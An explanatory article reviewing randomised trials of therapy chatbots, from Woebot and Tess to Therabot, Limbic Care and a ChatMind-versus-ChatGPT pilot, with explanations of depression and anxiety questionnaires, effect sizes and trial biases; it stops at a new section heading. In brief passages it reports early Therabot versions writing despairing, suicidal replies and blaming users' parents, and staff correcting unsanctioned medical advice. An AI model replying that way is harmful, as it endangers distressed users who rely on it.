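# Do AI chatbots improve mental health? The trial evidence and how it compares with face-to-face therapy

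## What counts as an AI therapy chatbot, and how do studies measure improvement?

An AI therapy chatbot is a computer program designed to ease psychological distress, most often depression or anxiety, by conversing with a person in writing or by voice. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that picked keywords out of the user's sentences and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people used it for emotional support. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that Weizenbaum argued against treating mental disorders this way.

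Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, give the usual reasons for building therapy chatbots: trained clinicians are scarce, therapy is expensive, and stigma keeps some people away from it. They date the first proper tests to 2015. Since then, researchers have tried chatbots with students, new mothers, adults with arthritis or diabetes, and patients of England's public therapy service. Whether the chatbots help depends a good deal on the type of chatbot and how researchers define improvement, and news coverage tends to blur both.

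### Scripted, generative and general-purpose chatbots

A scripted chatbot chooses among replies that people wrote in advance. Some follow a decision tree, a fixed set of rules that leads from one question to the next. Others use a classifier, software that sorts the user's message into a category such as "trouble sleeping", and then send a matching reply. Woebot, Tess and Wysa, three of the better-known products, are scripted chatbots.

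A generative chatbot writes each reply with a large language model instead of choosing from prewritten ones. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Therabot, from Dartmouth College in the United States, is a generative chatbot built for therapy. General assistants such as ChatGPT use the same kind of model. Their makers designed them for all kinds of tasks, but people also choose to talk to them about their troubles.

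Reviewers do not agree on the labels. Im and Woo sort chatbots into rule-based, hybrid and generative, while Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, use rule-based, retrieval-based and AI. Woebot shows how loose these terms are. Im and Woo describe it as an early rule-based program that matched patterns in the user's typing to the most relevant therapist-approved reply, yet their own comparison table lists a language model among its technologies. One of the reviews that Tieu and colleagues summarise files Woebot, Wysa and Youper together as "AI-driven". A simpler test is whether a person wrote the sentence before the user saw it. If so, the chatbot is scripted, however sophisticated the software that picked the sentence. (Youper, which Im and Woo call a hybrid but also credit with a custom language model, remains hard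 to place.)

The distinction matters because the chatbots people use often differ from those in the research. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies published up to March 2025 and classed only two of the programs as generative. Yet *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study at a German outpatient clinic, puts the share of survey respondents who use language-model chatbots for their mental health at roughly 25% to 50%. That range is imprecise because some of the surveys asked the general public and others asked only people who already used such chatbots. Even at the low end, many people are relying on a kind of chatbot that most of the older trials did not test, so a trial of Woebot is weak evidence for or against ChatGPT.

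### The same message in three programs

Most of the chatbots in trials borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. One main technique is behavioural activation, which means planning and doing small activities that lift mood. In an example from Im and Woo, a user decides to walk every morning, and the chatbot has them name a time and offers to record how they feel the next day. The other is cognitive restructuring, which means checking a painful thought against the evidence and looking for a fairer interpretation.

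In their example of restructuring, a user made a mistake in a meeting and now thinks everyone there believes they are incompetent. Woebot asks what evidence supports the belief, and the user concedes that nobody said so. Woebot then asks for another way to see the situation, and the user concludes that one mistake does not amount to incompetence. In a scripted program, all of the chatbot's lines are written before the user opens the app, and the software chooses which one to show. Words like "mistake" and "incompetent" trigger the thought-checking script, which contains the question about evidence and the follow-up.

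A scripted chatbot struggles when the user gives an answer the script doesn't cover. Suppose the chatbot asks for evidence and the user replies that the manager laughed, but that she laughs at everything. A therapist would recognise this evidence as ambiguous and work with it. The chatbot has to fit the answer into one of its categories, and if none fits, it sends a generic reply. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), lists the problems users then run into: stiff wording, repetition and insubstantial comfort. The advantage of a script is that a clinician can read every line the chatbot could send.

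A generative chatbot built for therapy processes the whole message, along with the conversation so far and its developers' instructions. Its reply could mention the laugh and ask whether the manager did anything else that suggested a low opinion. The developers' training or instructions would still steer the conversation towards weighing the evidence. But no clinician checks the reply before it is sent, and another user who types the same words may get a different one. Im and Woo say these programs need strict safeguards against misinformation and invented content.

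A general assistant might well produce the same question about evidence. It might also reassure the user, offer tips for the next meeting or draft an apology to the team, depending on how the user worded the request. There is no set course of sessions or treatment goal, and the company may replace the underlying model halfway through a study. A general assistant is therefore hard to test, because researchers cannot easily define the treatment that users received.

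### The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

Whatever the program, researchers mostly judge it by two short questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 covers the nine symptoms that American psychiatrists use to diagnose depression (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001, *The PHQ-9*). Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 uses the same scale for seven anxiety symptoms, such as being unable to stop worrying or having trouble relaxing, so totals run from 0 to 21 (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006, *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*). On both questionnaires, higher scores mean worse symptoms.

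| | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

Kroenke and colleagues chose 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the cut points for the bands partly because clinicians could remember them easily. They also checked that other cut points would not have changed their findings much.

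A high score is not a diagnosis either. When mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients, 88% of those with major depression had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, and 88% of those without it had scored lower. Because major depression was uncommon in the sample, only 36 of the 103 people who scored 10 or more had it. Trials that recruit by PHQ-9 score therefore include some people who have symptoms but whom a clinician would not diagnose. The two questionnaires also overlap. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the GAD-7 and an eight-item version of the PHQ-9, so gains on both are not independent evidence of improvement.

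The size of a meaningful fall in score is less settled than the severity bands. The common rule of thumb for the PHQ-9 is 5 points, which comes from *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004). In that study, some older patients filled in the form twice, a week apart, and the researchers doubled the standard error of measurement, which is roughly how much a score varies by chance. A fall of 5 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, but that doesn't mean the patient would notice a difference. For the GAD-7, *Sensitivity to change and minimal clinically important difference* (2020) puts the smallest important change at 4 points, based on patients with chronic depression.

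NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018), used in England's public therapy service, counts a fall of 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7 as reliable improvement, provided the other measure has not reliably worsened. To count as recovered, a patient must score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7 at the start of treatment, and below both cut-offs at the end. A patient can therefore recover without reliably improving, for example by dropping from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9, or improve by 10 points, from 24 to 14, and still not count as recovered.

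Other researchers asked patients whether they felt better. Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used data from 1,122 people in two depression trials to find the fall in score at which half of patients would say they did. It averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but depended heavily on the starting score. On the PHQ-9, the threshold was 3 points for people who started at 10 and 5 points for those who started at 15. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022), in *How much change is enough?*, followed 400 patients of British general practices and found a lower threshold of about 2 points on the PHQ-9. For moderately ill patients, they suggest a fall of around a fifth as a guide.

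So a 5-point drop is a reasonable threshold for someone who starts at 15, but a strict one for someone who starts at 8. Kounali and colleagues warn that if a treatment lowers everyone's score by the same amount, people with mild symptoms are unlikely to notice the improvement. This matters for chatbots because many trials recruit such people. Tieu and colleagues report that in one review of 15 trials with young people, eight used non-clinical samples and only one used a clinical sample.

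### Who the chatbot users are up against

People tend to sign up for a study when they feel bad, and a fair number would have felt better a month later anyway. Kounali and colleagues offered their patients no treatment, though most were already taking antidepressants, and symptom scores fell somewhat over the following weeks even among patients who said they felt the same. A study that follows only chatbot users cannot separate the chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened without it.

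A randomised trial can separate the chatbot's effect from other causes of change. Researchers assign people by chance to the chatbot or to a control group, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Symptoms changing on their own, treatment outside the trial and the effect of filling in the same form again should then be about equal in both groups. The difference between the groups at the end is an estimate of what the chatbot added compared with whatever the control group got.

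Control groups vary widely between trials. People on a waitlist receive nothing during the study and are promised the chatbot afterwards, so the trial shows whether the chatbot beats waiting. Some trials give the control group information, such as an e-book about depression. Others leave people with their usual care, which can differ substantially between places and patients, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials. An active control group gets something else to use, such as a workbook or another chatbot. This is a harder test than a waitlist because it also cancels out some of the benefit of having something to do and receiving attention, so the same effect is stronger evidence for the chatbot. Of the 15 youth trials, seven had an active control, four an information control and four a waitlist.

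When a trial compares a chatbot with a human therapist, failing to find a difference does not show that the two are equally good. Researchers usually address this with a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether any shortfall in the chatbot's results is smaller than a margin set in advance.

Randomisation protects the comparison only while the groups stay intact, and people abandon apps. In an invented trial, 100 people are given a chatbot. Sixty use it as planned and their scores fall by 6 points on average, while forty give up and theirs fall by 2. The average fall for all 100 is 4.4 points. If the control group's scores fall by 4 points, an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone as assigned, gives the chatbot an advantage of 0.4 points. A per-protocol analysis includes only the sixty who used the chatbot as planned, which raises the advantage to 2 points.

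The larger figure may overstate what the chatbot does for people who use it, because the sixty selected themselves. They may have had more energy, milder problems or more faith in the chatbot, and might have improved just as much with a workbook. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for planning trials, calls this healthy adherers bias and notes that researchers widely prefer intention-to-treat analysis.

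An intention-to-treat analysis can still be biased if some people don't return their final questionnaire. Researchers can estimate the missing scores from the ones they have, but this avoids bias only under strong assumptions. The people who don't respond are probably not typical. NHS England warns its clinics that patients with missing final scores tend to have improved less, and it counts them as not recovered.

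### From points to effect sizes

One trial may use the PHQ-9 and the next a depression questionnaire that runs to 63, so researchers convert differences to a common unit. They divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. The result is the effect size d:

d = (control group's mean − chatbot group's mean) ÷ pooled standard deviation

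pooled standard deviation = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their scores. Lower scores are better on these questionnaires, so with this order of subtraction, a positive d means the chatbot group did better. Some papers use the reverse order, so a benefit appears as a negative number.

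In small samples d runs slightly too high. The statistician Larry Hedges worked out a correction, and the corrected figure goes by the letter g:

g = d × (1 − 3 ÷ (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1))

Converting d to g shrinks the value by about 3% in a trial of 28 people and by less than half a percent in a trial of 200, so readers can usually treat the two as the same.

Suppose a chatbot group and a control group both start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 that doesn't change. (The two trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues combined had starting standard deviations of 5.8 and 5.7, so 5 is a little low but realistic.) At the end, the chatbot group averages 10 and the control group averages 12.

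The chatbot group's score has fallen by 5 points, a within-group change of 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0. The control group's score has fallen by 3 points without the chatbot, a change of 0.6. The effect size, which compares the two groups, is (12 − 10) ÷ 5 = 0.4. Kroenke and colleagues repeat the conventional labels for differences between groups, 0.5 for moderate and 0.8 for large. Applying those labels to the within-group change would wrongly make this chatbot's effect look large, when the difference between groups is less than moderate. Much of the confusion about chatbots and therapy comes from comparing within-group changes with between-group effect sizes.

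With an effect size (d) of 0.4, a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 61% chance of ending with a lower score than a randomly chosen member of the control group, compared with 50% if the chatbot added nothing. This assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, in which case the probability is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. On the same assumptions, half of the chatbot group would finish below the clinical cut-off of 10, against about 34% of the control group.

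The 2-point gap isn't directly comparable to the 5-point threshold, which is how far a single patient's score has to fall. The gap is an average over people who improved a lot, people who didn't improve and people who got worse. Effect sizes can also mislead, because they depend on how much participants' scores vary. If the trial had admitted only people with very similar scores, the standard deviation might have been 4, and the same 2-point gap would have been an effect size of 0.5.

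An effect size is an estimate, and its confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 people in each group, an effect of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.68, so the benefit is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to more than moderate. Reviews that pool many trials sometimes add a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall.

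### What a pilot study is for

Many chatbot studies are pilots, small studies that researchers run before committing to a full trial. A pilot can establish feasibility, meaning whether enough people sign up, keep using the chatbot and return their questionnaires, and whether the software works reliably. It can also establish acceptability, meaning whether people find the chatbot tolerable or useful enough to continue with. A few dozen participants are enough for this. If half of them have stopped opening the app by the second week, researchers find that out before spending money on a large trial.

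A trial with a few dozen people is too small to estimate an effect size precisely. Im and Woo include a randomised pilot in Sweden with 28 participants. If a trial of that size were split evenly into two groups, an observed effect size of 0.4 would have a confidence interval from about −0.35 to 1.15, which ranges from moderate harm to a very large benefit.

The problem is worse because journals and companies have most reason to publicise pilots with statistically significant results. With 14 people in each group, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if the observed effect is about 0.78 or more. If the true effect is 0.4, roughly one such pilot in six will reach significance, and each of those will report an effect nearly double the true one or larger. Researchers need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4.

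## What have the main trials of scripted and generative chatbots found?

The trials that gave scripted chatbots credibility were small, with 70 people for Woebot, 75 for Tess and 81 for the Polish chatbot Fido. Generative chatbots have been tested in larger trials, with up to 540 people. Results depend heavily on what the control group got, so size matters less than it might seem. Chatbots have mostly done well when the control group got nothing or an ebook, but have mostly failed to beat a CBT workbook or another chatbot.

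### Woebot, Tess and Fido

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports Woebot's first trial, which took place in early 2017. The researchers advertised on social media to a US university community for students who thought they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Of the 115 sign-ups confirmed by email, they excluded 45 as the work of bots, leaving 70 students aged 18 to 28. They call these students a non-clinical population, which understates how unwell many of them felt. Nearly half scored as moderately severe or severe on the PHQ-9, and about three-quarters scored as severe on the GAD-7.

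A computer assigned 34 of them to Woebot for two weeks. Every day or two, the program messaged them to ask what was going on and how they felt, then taught a small piece of CBT with a video or a word game. The other 36 got a link to a free US National Institute of Mental Health ebook on depression among college students. In the ebook group, 31% dropped out, compared with 9% in the Woebot group.

Woebot users checked in about 12 times on average. After adjusting for starting scores and estimating missing ones, the researchers put the average final PHQ-9 score at 11.1 for the Woebot group and 13.7 for the ebook group, an effect size of 0.44. The sample was small, so the confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.9. The groups did not differ on anxiety, which fell in both among students who finished the study.

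The ebook was a weak control because it described depression and its treatments but taught no CBT, and few people would go back to it every day for two weeks. The trial could show that Woebot worked better than reading information, but not whether the benefit came from the conversation or the CBT exercises inside it. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an interactive online CBT course as the next control. They also had a stake in the outcome, since Darcy, one of the team, founded the company behind Woebot.

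On the individual PHQ-9 questions, the Woebot group improved by far the most on restlessness or slowed movement (a within-group change of 2.09), while "feeling down" barely changed (0.14). This is an odd pattern for a depression treatment, though it might be noise from a small sample.

Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018), in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, ran nearly the same trial with a different chatbot, Tess. They recruited 75 students from 15 US universities and gave the control group the same ebook. Tess sent prewritten replies through a messaging app. It drew on several kinds of therapy besides CBT and offered more of whichever kind the user had found helpful. Tess messaged one group of 24 daily for two weeks and another group of 26 less often for four weeks. Only one person dropped out. The students had much milder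 symptoms than those in the Woebot trial, with average starting scores between 6.7 and 8.2 on the PHQ-9.

The two-week Tess group was less depressed at the end than the ebook group (effect size 0.68, Fulmer et al.). The four-week group showed no significant advantage on depression. Both Tess groups did better than the ebook group on anxiety.

These results are less reliable than they look. The ebook group started with worse scores on both questionnaires and then deteriorated, which widened the gap. It also filled in its final questionnaires after about four weeks, while the two-week Tess group did so after about two. The only significant result for depression therefore compares students at different points in the term. If exams were approaching, for example, the ebook group could have felt worse for reasons unrelated to the ebook.

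The 2018 paper presented two sympathetic replies as Tess's, but the same sentences appear word for word in the earlier Woebot paper as examples of Woebot's replies. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, deleted the quotes and described their inclusion as an oversight. They could not replace them with real replies because Tess's maker, X2AI, had gone out of business and the chat transcripts no longer existed, so nobody can now check what Tess told the students. The correction did not change the trial's results.

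A later pilot of Tess was less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression in University Students* compared 39 students who had access to Tess with 34 controls and found no significant difference in depression after eight weeks. Anxiety was about 3 points lower in the Tess group, but that difference was not significant either, and only 50 students supplied anxiety scores.

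The Fido trial compared a chatbot with self-help material that taught the same skills, a kind of control the Woebot trial lacked. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* (Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues, 2024) reports on 81 Polish adults aged 18 to 35, recruited through Facebook and Instagram. All had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and none was in treatment. One group used Fido, which ran inside Facebook Messenger, interpreted users' messages with a classifier and often offered a list of options to pick from. The other group received material from *Mind Over Mood*, a CBT self-help book. Both taught people to spot distorted thoughts and question them. The study lasted two weeks, at the end of which 74 people remained, and there was a follow-up a month later.

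Depression and anxiety fell in both the group using the chatbot Fido and the group given a book, with no significant difference between them, and the improvement held at one month. The researchers had expected the chatbot to work better, but did not tell the participants this. The book group also spent more time on average, 118 minutes compared with 79 for the Fido group.

With 74 people, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.65 or more, so Karkosz and colleagues may have missed a modest advantage for Fido. The Fido and Woebot trials were about the same size and length, but Fido, whose control group had CBT to read, did not show the advantage that Woebot did. Perhaps much of what Woebot's users gained came from the exercises, which a book can also supply. The comparison is loose, since the programs, languages and participants all differed. XiaoE, a CBT chatbot in the table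 compiled by Im and Woo, is also a counterexample. In a one-week trial with 148 Chinese students, it reduced depression more than both an ebook and a generic chatbot.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a version of Woebot for postpartum depression its "breakthrough device" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval. Woebot is no longer available. The company announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on June 30 (HLTH, 2025, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*). Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements, and argued that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*).

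By then the company had tried out generative AI. Campellone and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial of a generative version that examined user experience and safeguards on what the program could write. Trials of the old version are still being published, including *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (April 2026), in which participants used Woebot for eight weeks. Patients today cannot download Woebot, so the participants' experience with it is of little practical use to them.

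### Therabot

Generative chatbots reached proper trials later than scripted ones, and Therabot's early problems help explain why. Clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and psychiatrist Michael Heinz began work on it at Dartmouth in 2019. The first version's replies were despairing and included suicidal statements, and the second version's replies blamed the user's parents for everything, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). For the trial version, the team created its own training dialogues between therapist and patient, based on CBT. More than 90% of an earlier version's replies had matched good therapeutic practice, which Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gave the team the confidence to run the trial.

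Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults from across the United States through Meta advertisements and grouped them by whether they had major depressive disorder, had generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The sample was more clinical than those in the student trials, though it was still made up of people who answered an online advertisement. Almost three-quarters of those who got Therabot were not receiving medication or other therapy at the time.

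Researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For the first four weeks, the app prompted users daily to write about how they were feeling, and they could also start a conversation at any time. For the next four weeks, they could still use the app but received no prompts. Both groups filled in questionnaires at four and eight weeks.

About 95% of the group interacted with Therabot, and those who did averaged 260 messages, 24 days of use and 6.2 hours in total. Heinz and colleagues report these as totals for the four-week study period, but at least one person used the app on 60 days, so the figures must include some later use. Either way, Therabot's users averaged several times as much use as Fido's users did in their two weeks.

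Staff checked Therabot's conversations with 106 people and stepped in 28 times, possibly more than once for the same person. They did so 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot should not have written, such as medical advice. If Therabot detected talk of suicide, it also showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line.

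Symptoms of all three conditions had fallen significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waitlist group at both four and eight weeks. Im and Woo put the between-group effect sizes at about 0.85 for depression, 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight and body image. All three are large by the usual convention, and the figure for depression is nearly twice Woebot's. The estimates are also imprecise. If a single comparison had included all 210 people, an effect of 0.85 would have had a confidence interval of about 0.57 to 1.13. The result for each condition will include fewer people, so its interval will be wider.

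The best-known results of the Therabot trial are the average symptom reductions that Dartmouth announced for its users: 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns. The university's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) still led with those percentages. They measure change within the Therabot group and don't compare it with the waitlist group.

Suppose, using invented scores, that depressed users went from 15 to just above 7 on the PHQ-9, a fall of 51%, while people on the waitlist went from 15 to 11. About half of the users' improvement would then have happened without Therabot, so the 51% fall would overstate its effect.

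The three percentages are also a poor guide to where Therabot worked best. The between-group effects for depression and eating concerns were almost identical (0.85 and 0.82), even though depression scores fell by 51% and eating-concern scores by only 19%. A percentage fall depends on how the questionnaire assigns points, how high people scored at the start and how much they would have improved anyway, all of which vary from one condition to the next.

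Because the control group only waited, the difference between the groups includes any effects of Therabot's replies, the daily reminder to reflect on one's mood, the hope that comes with getting a new treatment, and the control group's disappointment at not getting it. A diary app with daily prompts might have produced some of the same benefit, but the trial can't show how much. The trial also included no therapists, so it does not directly support Jacobson's remarks that the results match outpatient therapy. Heinz and colleagues call for future research to compare Therabot with an active control and with the same amount of in-person therapy.

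The trial also tested a chatbot under human supervision. Those 28 conversations might have ended without serious harm if staff had not stepped in, but no one knows, and the study doesn't show how Therabot performs unsupervised. When the results came out, Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health fully on its own. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the American Psychological Association, which has warned about unregulated therapy chatbots, was pleased with the clinical training that had gone into Therabot. The association's spokesperson said the chatbot was "demonstrating some efficacy and safety".

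The best-known result for generative chatbots comes from one trial that compared Therabot with a waitlist, and no second set of Therabot results has appeared so far. In July 2026 Dartmouth said that several more trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start, and that Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company, Therabot Labs, to eventually bring the chatbot into use. A month later Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether it would go on sale (*Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?*, 2026). Other products called Therabot, including a subscription wellness app, have no connection with Dartmouth or its trial.

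### Limbic Care against a workbook

Limbic, a British company, tested its chatbot against a stronger alternative. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Participants had to score at least 7 on the GAD-7 or 9 on the PHQ-9. Both cut-offs were a point lower than planned because of an error in running the study. Nobody was in therapy, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. The average participant had mild to moderate symptoms, with a PHQ-9 score of about 10.

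The 322 people in the app group used Limbic Care, which combines a language model with software that checks messages to and from the user. If a message suggests the user is in crisis, for example, this software redirects them to crisis support. Users could chat freely, work through CBT exercises by conversation, or take a "guided session", in which the chatbot explores a problem and then recommends an exercise that fits it. The other 218 people got a digital workbook with text, pictures and boxes to fill in. Limbic's CBT therapists wrote the workbook to have the same lessons and exercises as the app, in the same order. This is one of the more informative designs in the field because both groups got the CBT, but only the app group got the conversation and tailoring.

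The study ran for six weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers paid participants to complete weekly surveys but not to use the app or the workbook, and encouraged both groups to use theirs four times a week. About 17% of each group did not complete the last survey. That is low for a study of this kind, and the similar rates make it less likely that dropout biased the comparison.

App users opened the app 2.4 times as often as workbook users opened the workbook, and spent 3.8 times as long with it. Even so, the average app user opened it only about 10 times over the six weeks, well short of the 24 the researchers had encouraged. They spent about an hour in it, compared with 16 minutes for the average workbook user.

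McFadyen and colleagues had predicted that the app would do better than the workbook, but it showed no overall advantage on depression or anxiety. Depression scores (PHQ-9) fell by about 3 points in both groups. Anxiety scores (GAD-7) fell by slightly under 3 points with the app and by about 3.5 with the workbook, whose users had started about a point higher. The two groups reported similar rates of adverse events.

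Unlike the Fido result, this one is hard to attribute to a small sample. A trial of this size has roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, so it would almost certainly have detected an advantage over the workbook as large as Woebot's over the ebook.

The result could mean that conversation makes CBT exercises more pleasant without making them work better. It could also mean that hardly anyone used either the chatbot or the workbook enough for the difference to matter, since an hour over six weeks is little therapy. The workbook group's results make the second explanation more plausible, because 16 minutes with a PDF is unlikely to have lowered people's depression scores by a quarter. A good part of the improvement in both groups would probably have happened anyway, as it tends to when researchers select people for having high scores. Limbic users' depression scores fell by about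 30%, but like Therabot's 51%, that figure includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot.

In its 2024 summary, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, the company wrote that the app is "as safe and effective as digital workbooks". This claim goes further than the published analysis. Supporting it would have required a non-inferiority test, which the researchers had planned but replaced with a test of whether the app was better than the workbook. Still, the trial was large enough that any difference between the two is unlikely to be big.

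The researchers had also planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but they measured time spent instead because they couldn't track individual pages of the workbook. They excluded nine people in the workbook group who had used both the workbook and the app, so the analysis was not strictly intention-to-treat. According to the dates in the paper, they registered the study five days after inviting people to take part. None of this seems likely to have changed the result on symptoms, which went against the company's hopes.

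McFadyen and colleagues also report that anxiety fell further in people who used the guided sessions. They rightly treat this as only a lead for future research. Only about 30% of the app group completed a guided session, and because those people chose to do it, they might have done well with the workbook too. Testing the idea would require a trial that randomly assigns people to guided sessions.

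### ChatMind against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) directly compare a specially built therapy chatbot with a general assistant in a pilot trial. If the general assistant works as well, the effort that goes into therapy chatbots is harder to justify. They recruited native English speakers, mostly in the United States and Canada, between November 2024 and February 2025. There was no minimum symptom score, but people in psychiatric treatment could not take part. Some participants came through VOS, a wellbeing app from the same parent company as the therapy chatbot, and on average participants already had a favourable view of AI therapy.

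The analysis covers 147 people. Of these, 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, a brief approach in which the client settles on a goal and looks for a small step towards it. Another 60 used ChatGPT and were told to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires and agreed not to use any chatbot for psychological help. They were effectively a waitlist group, because everyone could use ChatMind afterwards.

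In the ChatMind group, 39% of participants finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues suspect that ChatMind's rigid format and the promo code needed to get into the app put people off. The ChatGPT figure may be too high, because participants in that group confirmed their own sessions each week, while the researchers could see when ChatMind sessions had started.

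The paper reports dropout inconsistently. According to its table of participants, 66% of the ChatMind group dropped out, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the controls. According to its text, 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey, which would mean roughly equal dropout of 35% to 40%. Even by the lower figures, more than a third of the final scores are missing, and the statistical model has to compensate for them.

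The results below are intention-to-treat effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. (For the three symptom scales, the signs are the reverse of those in the paper.)

| | ChatMind against no chatbot | ChatGPT against no chatbot | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
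| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Both chatbot groups did better than the control group on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, by about 2.5 points. Neither did better on anxiety, well-being or the ODSIS, another depression questionnaire, which also measures how much depression interferes with daily life. The two chatbot groups did not differ significantly from each other on any measure.

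The PHQ-9 result is less solid than it looks from its confidence interval. Kuta and colleagues had predicted that ChatMind would help, so they tested only for a benefit. After correcting for eight planned comparisons, they got a P value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Testing for both benefit and harm with the same correction would have given about 0.09. They had no such prediction for ChatGPT against the control group, and treat that comparison as exploratory. Part of the gap also comes from a slight rise in the control group's scores, while scores in the other two groups fell.

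The two depression scales may have given different results because low mood lifts before daily life gets easier, which is roughly how Kuta and colleagues explain it, or because the PHQ-9 result was partly luck. Results were similarly split in a Woebot trial of 192 women who had recently given birth, listed in Im and Woo's table. Compared with usual care, PHQ-9 scores improved, but scores on a depression questionnaire designed for new mothers did not. In both trials, the PHQ-9 alone would give too positive a picture.

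Chatbots have generally been less successful at reducing anxiety than depression. Tess and Therabot reduced anxiety significantly more than their control conditions did, but Woebot, Fido, Limbic Care and ChatMind did not. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, also finds a benefit for depression but none for anxiety.

The trial was too small to show that specialised therapy chatbots are no better than ChatGPT. For the PHQ-9, the interval runs from −0.39 to 0.46, so ChatMind could be moderately better or moderately worse. In the per-protocol analysis, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead on both depression scales, again without a significant difference. The trial does give a reason to doubt that ChatMind's therapeutic method explains its advantage over no chatbot, because ChatGPT had no such method and did about as well.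 That advantage may have come from putting a problem into words three times a week, or simply from being given something to try.

The evidence comparing safety is even weaker. Kuta and colleagues report no incidents in either group, but they excluded people in psychiatric treatment and relied on ChatGPT's built-in safeguards for the ChatGPT group. A three-week trial of a few dozen fairly healthy volunteers could easily miss a harm that affects one user in a hundred. The ChatGPT group used the free version available at the time, which ran on GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model once people reached their message limit. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the current ones.

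## How large is the average effect when trials are pooled, and why do the reviews disagree?

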